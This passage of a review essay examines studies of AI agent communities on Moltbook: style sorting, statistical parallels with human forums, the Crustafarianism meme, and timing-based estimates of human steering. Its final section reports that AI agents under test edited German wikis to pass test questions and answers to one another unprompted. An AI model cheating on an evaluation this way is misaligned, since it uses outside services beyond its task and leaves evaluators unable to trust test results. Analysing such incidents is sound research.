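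Li, Han and colleagues then asked whether agents had adapted to their communities. Agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks did not become more alike. But newcomers' first posts already resembled the submolt they had chosen, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a different submolt picked at random. Agents whose posts were typical of their community also stayed slightly longer, for 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities become distinct by attracting and keeping compatible agents, not by changing them.

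Agents with little memory, though, could also match a submolt's style in their first post by reading the submolt and copying it. They could do this again on every visit without changing gradually. Agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well first posts matched, so their stated interests can't account for much of it. Their full instructions might explain more, but those aren't public. But if copying had made submolts more uniform over time, long-standing members should have become more alike too. The study is therefore stronger evidence against copying as the cause of that growing uniformity than against copying in general.

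One could separate copying from sorting by checking whether the same agent writes differently in two submolts. About 14% of the agents in MoltNet were active in more than one submolt.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is jargon. In the submolt "agentinfrastructure", for instance, words about regulation replaced general technical words. The regulatory words already existed, so a change of subject could explain the shift without any new convention.

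### What matches human forums

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia asked more broadly whether activity on Moltbook follows the same statistical patterns as activity on human sites. Their dataset of 4 million posts covers the site's first eight months, to October 6, 2026. By the end of that period, agents were publishing roughly 10,000 posts a day, and the number of weekly active agents had fallen from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that. Before analysing the data, the researchers removed posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. These were only 0.8% of posts but had about half of all the comments collected.

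| Pattern | Moltbook | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post | Most posts get few and a handful get very many | Similar on Reddit, with slightly more very large discussions |
| New comments as a post ages | Growth slows roughly in proportion to the post's age | Similar on Twitter |
| Direct replies as discussions grow | Rise in proportion to total comments | Similar on Reddit |
| Upvotes as discussions grow | Rise more slowly than total comments | Rise in proportion on Reddit |

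On Moltbook, a discussion with ten times as many comments as another has only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia ruled out several explanations, including downvotes, which made up 0.31% of all votes. Agents instructed to upvote generously would be expected to downvote this rarely.

Reply chains on Moltbook also rarely go beyond a few levels. By the fitted relationship, a discussion 100 times larger is only about 1.6 times as deep. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 122,438 posts from the site's first days and likewise found a few heavily connected agents and little back-and-forth between pairs.

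The similarities don't show that agents have human-like customs. Whether people or programs are reading, a feed that ranks popular posts higher can concentrate attention on a few of them, and new posts will push old ones out of view.

### Crustafarianism

The best-known story on Moltbook is a mock religion about lobsters. Fortune reports that Crustafarianism has five tenets and a guiding text called "The Book of Molt". According to RealClearReligion's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism* (2026), the tenets include "memory is sacred", meaning that everything must be recorded, and "the shell is mutable", meaning that change is good.

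*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced Crustafarianism, a religion on Moltbook, to a post from the evening of January 29, which announced that the "Church of Molt" was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. The next day, an X user called rk claimed that an AI agent had designed the faith, written its theology and built a website for it overnight. In the post, which ForkLog reproduces, rk said they gave the agent access to Moltbook, went to sleep and woke up to "43 prophets". New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* shows artwork from the website, including a lobster floating through space.

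At least one person therefore helped, by connecting the agent and publicising the result. It is less clear what rk told the agent beforehand. Michigan Public (2026) notes that makers can give their agents personalities. Ning Li argues that a person probably wrote the founding post, because it is deliberately absurd and its account posted at irregular times. The absurdity is weak evidence, since language models readily write absurd scripture.

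Much of the content also came from material that every agent had. The names Moltbook and OpenClaw suggest shells and claws, and the identity file that Dube and colleagues inspected describes the agent's files as its memory, which resembles the tenet about recording everything. Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform* adds that the doctrine follows the structure of the first chapter of Genesis, which appears many times in any large language model's training data. Another group of agents on the same site might well have invented something similar.

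The doctrine itself is weaker evidence of a shared narrative than its adoption by other agents would be. The 43 prophets suggest that the story spread quickly, but the number comes from rk, and one person can run many accounts. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents. According to Ning Li, Crustafarianism appeared in 0.51% of content before a shutdown at the end of January and in 0.18% afterwards. Across the six viral themes in Li's study, an average of 91% of the content was in new posts and 9% in replies. That looks more like repeated announcements than agents developing a story together, although a new post can also continue an earlier one.

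### How much of it was human?

The objection to Crustafarianism has also been made about Moltbook more widely. Ning Li argues that people were behind most of what made Moltbook famous, and tries to detect their influence from the timing of posts. An agent acting on its own wakes on a schedule, so its posts should come at regular intervals. Irregular posts suggest that a person prompted the agent, since a person can do so at any time.

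For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. A result below 0.5 counted as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. The data covered January 27 to February 10. Of the 55,932 agents in it, only the 9,838 with at least five posts could be classified:

| Timing | Share of classified agents |
|---|---|
| Regular, counted as autonomous | 15.3% |
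| In between | 29.9% |
| Irregular, counted as human-influenced | 54.8% |

However, an autonomous agent can easily look irregular, because it doesn't have to post at every heartbeat. If it decides independently each time whether to post, and posts one time in ten, its score will be about 0.95. It would score below 0.5 only if it posted at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats.

Li checks the method mainly against the shutdown that followed a security breach, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, so Li infers that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere Li attributes a rise in regular accounts after the restart to automatic agents resuming before people did.

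The shutdown, which Li says lasted 44 hours, could also have made accounts look irregular. If one of an agent's ten posting intervals was the 44-hour gap and the other nine were exactly four hours, its score would be 1.5. It would then count as human-influenced unless Li left the gap out.

Li also reports that none of the six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but the timing method could classify only four of the accounts that started them. Since 15.3% of classified accounts were autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include none about half the time. A theme's prevalence after the restart doesn't settle where it came from either, because the phrase "my human" fell more sharply than Crustafarianism did, yet Li attributes the phrase to Moltbook's own instructions.

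So 54.8% is a poor estimate of the share of agents that people were steering. But people could certainly steer them. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that the exposed database let anyone post as any agent.

The evidence of mass commenting is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the 405,707 comments in one of Li's samples, nearly all on February 5. When two of them commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. Two of the same accounts also wrote about 18% of the comments in Li, Li and Zhou's data. After February 5, the four accounts' share fell to 0.5%. Phrase counts that include these accounts' comments from that week will mostly measure the output of a few scripts.

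Li describes what remained as more like broadcasting than conversation. As in Dube and colleagues' data, nearly all comments replied directly to a post. Only about 1% of links between agents were mutual, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. In 86% of first contacts between two agents, one commented on a new post with few upvotes. These figures cover the whole network, including agents that Li counts as human-influenced, so they don't isolate autonomous behaviour. They do suggest that agents mostly met through the feed, which is how a shared record would have to influence them.

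### The three tests on a single site

Arbitrariness is the hardest test to apply because nobody can restart Moltbook and see whether agents invent a different religion. Submolts are a weak substitute for separate runs, since they cover different subjects, agents choose which to join, and all agents receive the same instructions. A more informative comparison would use submolts on similar subjects and look at choices the subject doesn't affect, such as how agents greet one another.

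Some patterns on Moltbook persisted, with differences between submolts' vocabularies lasting for weeks and the relationship between upvotes and comments for months. But some agents may have carried habits over in their own files. The studies disagree about whether Moltbook's agents have memory. Li, Li and Zhou list them as having it, while Li, Han and colleagues treat them as having none. None of these studies varied what agents could remember.

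The Moltbook studies didn't remove or replace the feed, so they can't show that the norms, vocabulary and stories depend on it. The shutdown doesn't show this either, because it interrupted both the agents and their owners.

### A wiki whose pages act as separate runs

Activity on a few small German wikis comes closer to what these tests require. In May and June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's testing system discovered that they could edit the wikis. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions, and agents used the wikis to pass questions and answers to others taking the same test. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. A typical agent was active for about two hours and had private memory only during its own test.

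De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 edits made to a wiki under 1,201 usernames. The wiki's records show what was on each page before every edit. The researchers chose 17 cases in which agents could write the same thing in two ways, and compared each agent's first choice with what was already on the page.

Agents copied each form almost in proportion to its share of earlier uses on the page. When the page and recent edits elsewhere favoured different forms, agents followed the page in 72% of 348 cases. As a result, usage was fairly consistent within each page but differed between pages. Two uses were 19 percentage points more likely to match if they came from the same page.

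De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia describe the choices with a formula equivalent to the earlier rule of proportional copying with a prior, in which an agent sometimes ignores what it reads. The last column below shows how much of a page's initial departure from the prior should remain, on average, after the page grows from ten uses to 100. It is calculated from their average figures.

| Kind of choice | Example | Chance of ignoring the page | Departure remaining |
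|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question | 9% | 82% |
| Near-synonyms | "deadline" or "horizon" | 23% | 59% |
| Typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 28% | 53% |

Coined names come closest to a convention, because the model's prior affects them least and a page that starts with one is likely to keep it for a long time.

Usernames were more like fashions. Agents built them from pieces such as "Scout" and "Helper", mostly copied from the previous 30 names, and the most popular pieces changed from day to day.

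The wiki also shows how human-like statistics can arise without human-like preferences. A few pages attracted far more agents than the rest. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia reproduced this pattern with a model in which agents either start a page or pick an existing page at random from the last 100 edits. Each edit puts its page back on the list, which makes another edit to that page more likely.

This evidence is observational, and the records don't show what agents read. Agents on the same page were often doing the same task, so the task's wording may have led them to the same form. This explanation is less likely for names that agents coined on the wiki, but an experiment that swapped the text of two pages would be more conclusive.

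It is also uncertain whether the differences would have lasted. Proportional copying with a prior has only one equilibrium, so if agents had kept writing, every page should eventually have drifted towards the same mix of forms. Most pages never came close to that mix because agents typically stopped writing on them after about an hour.
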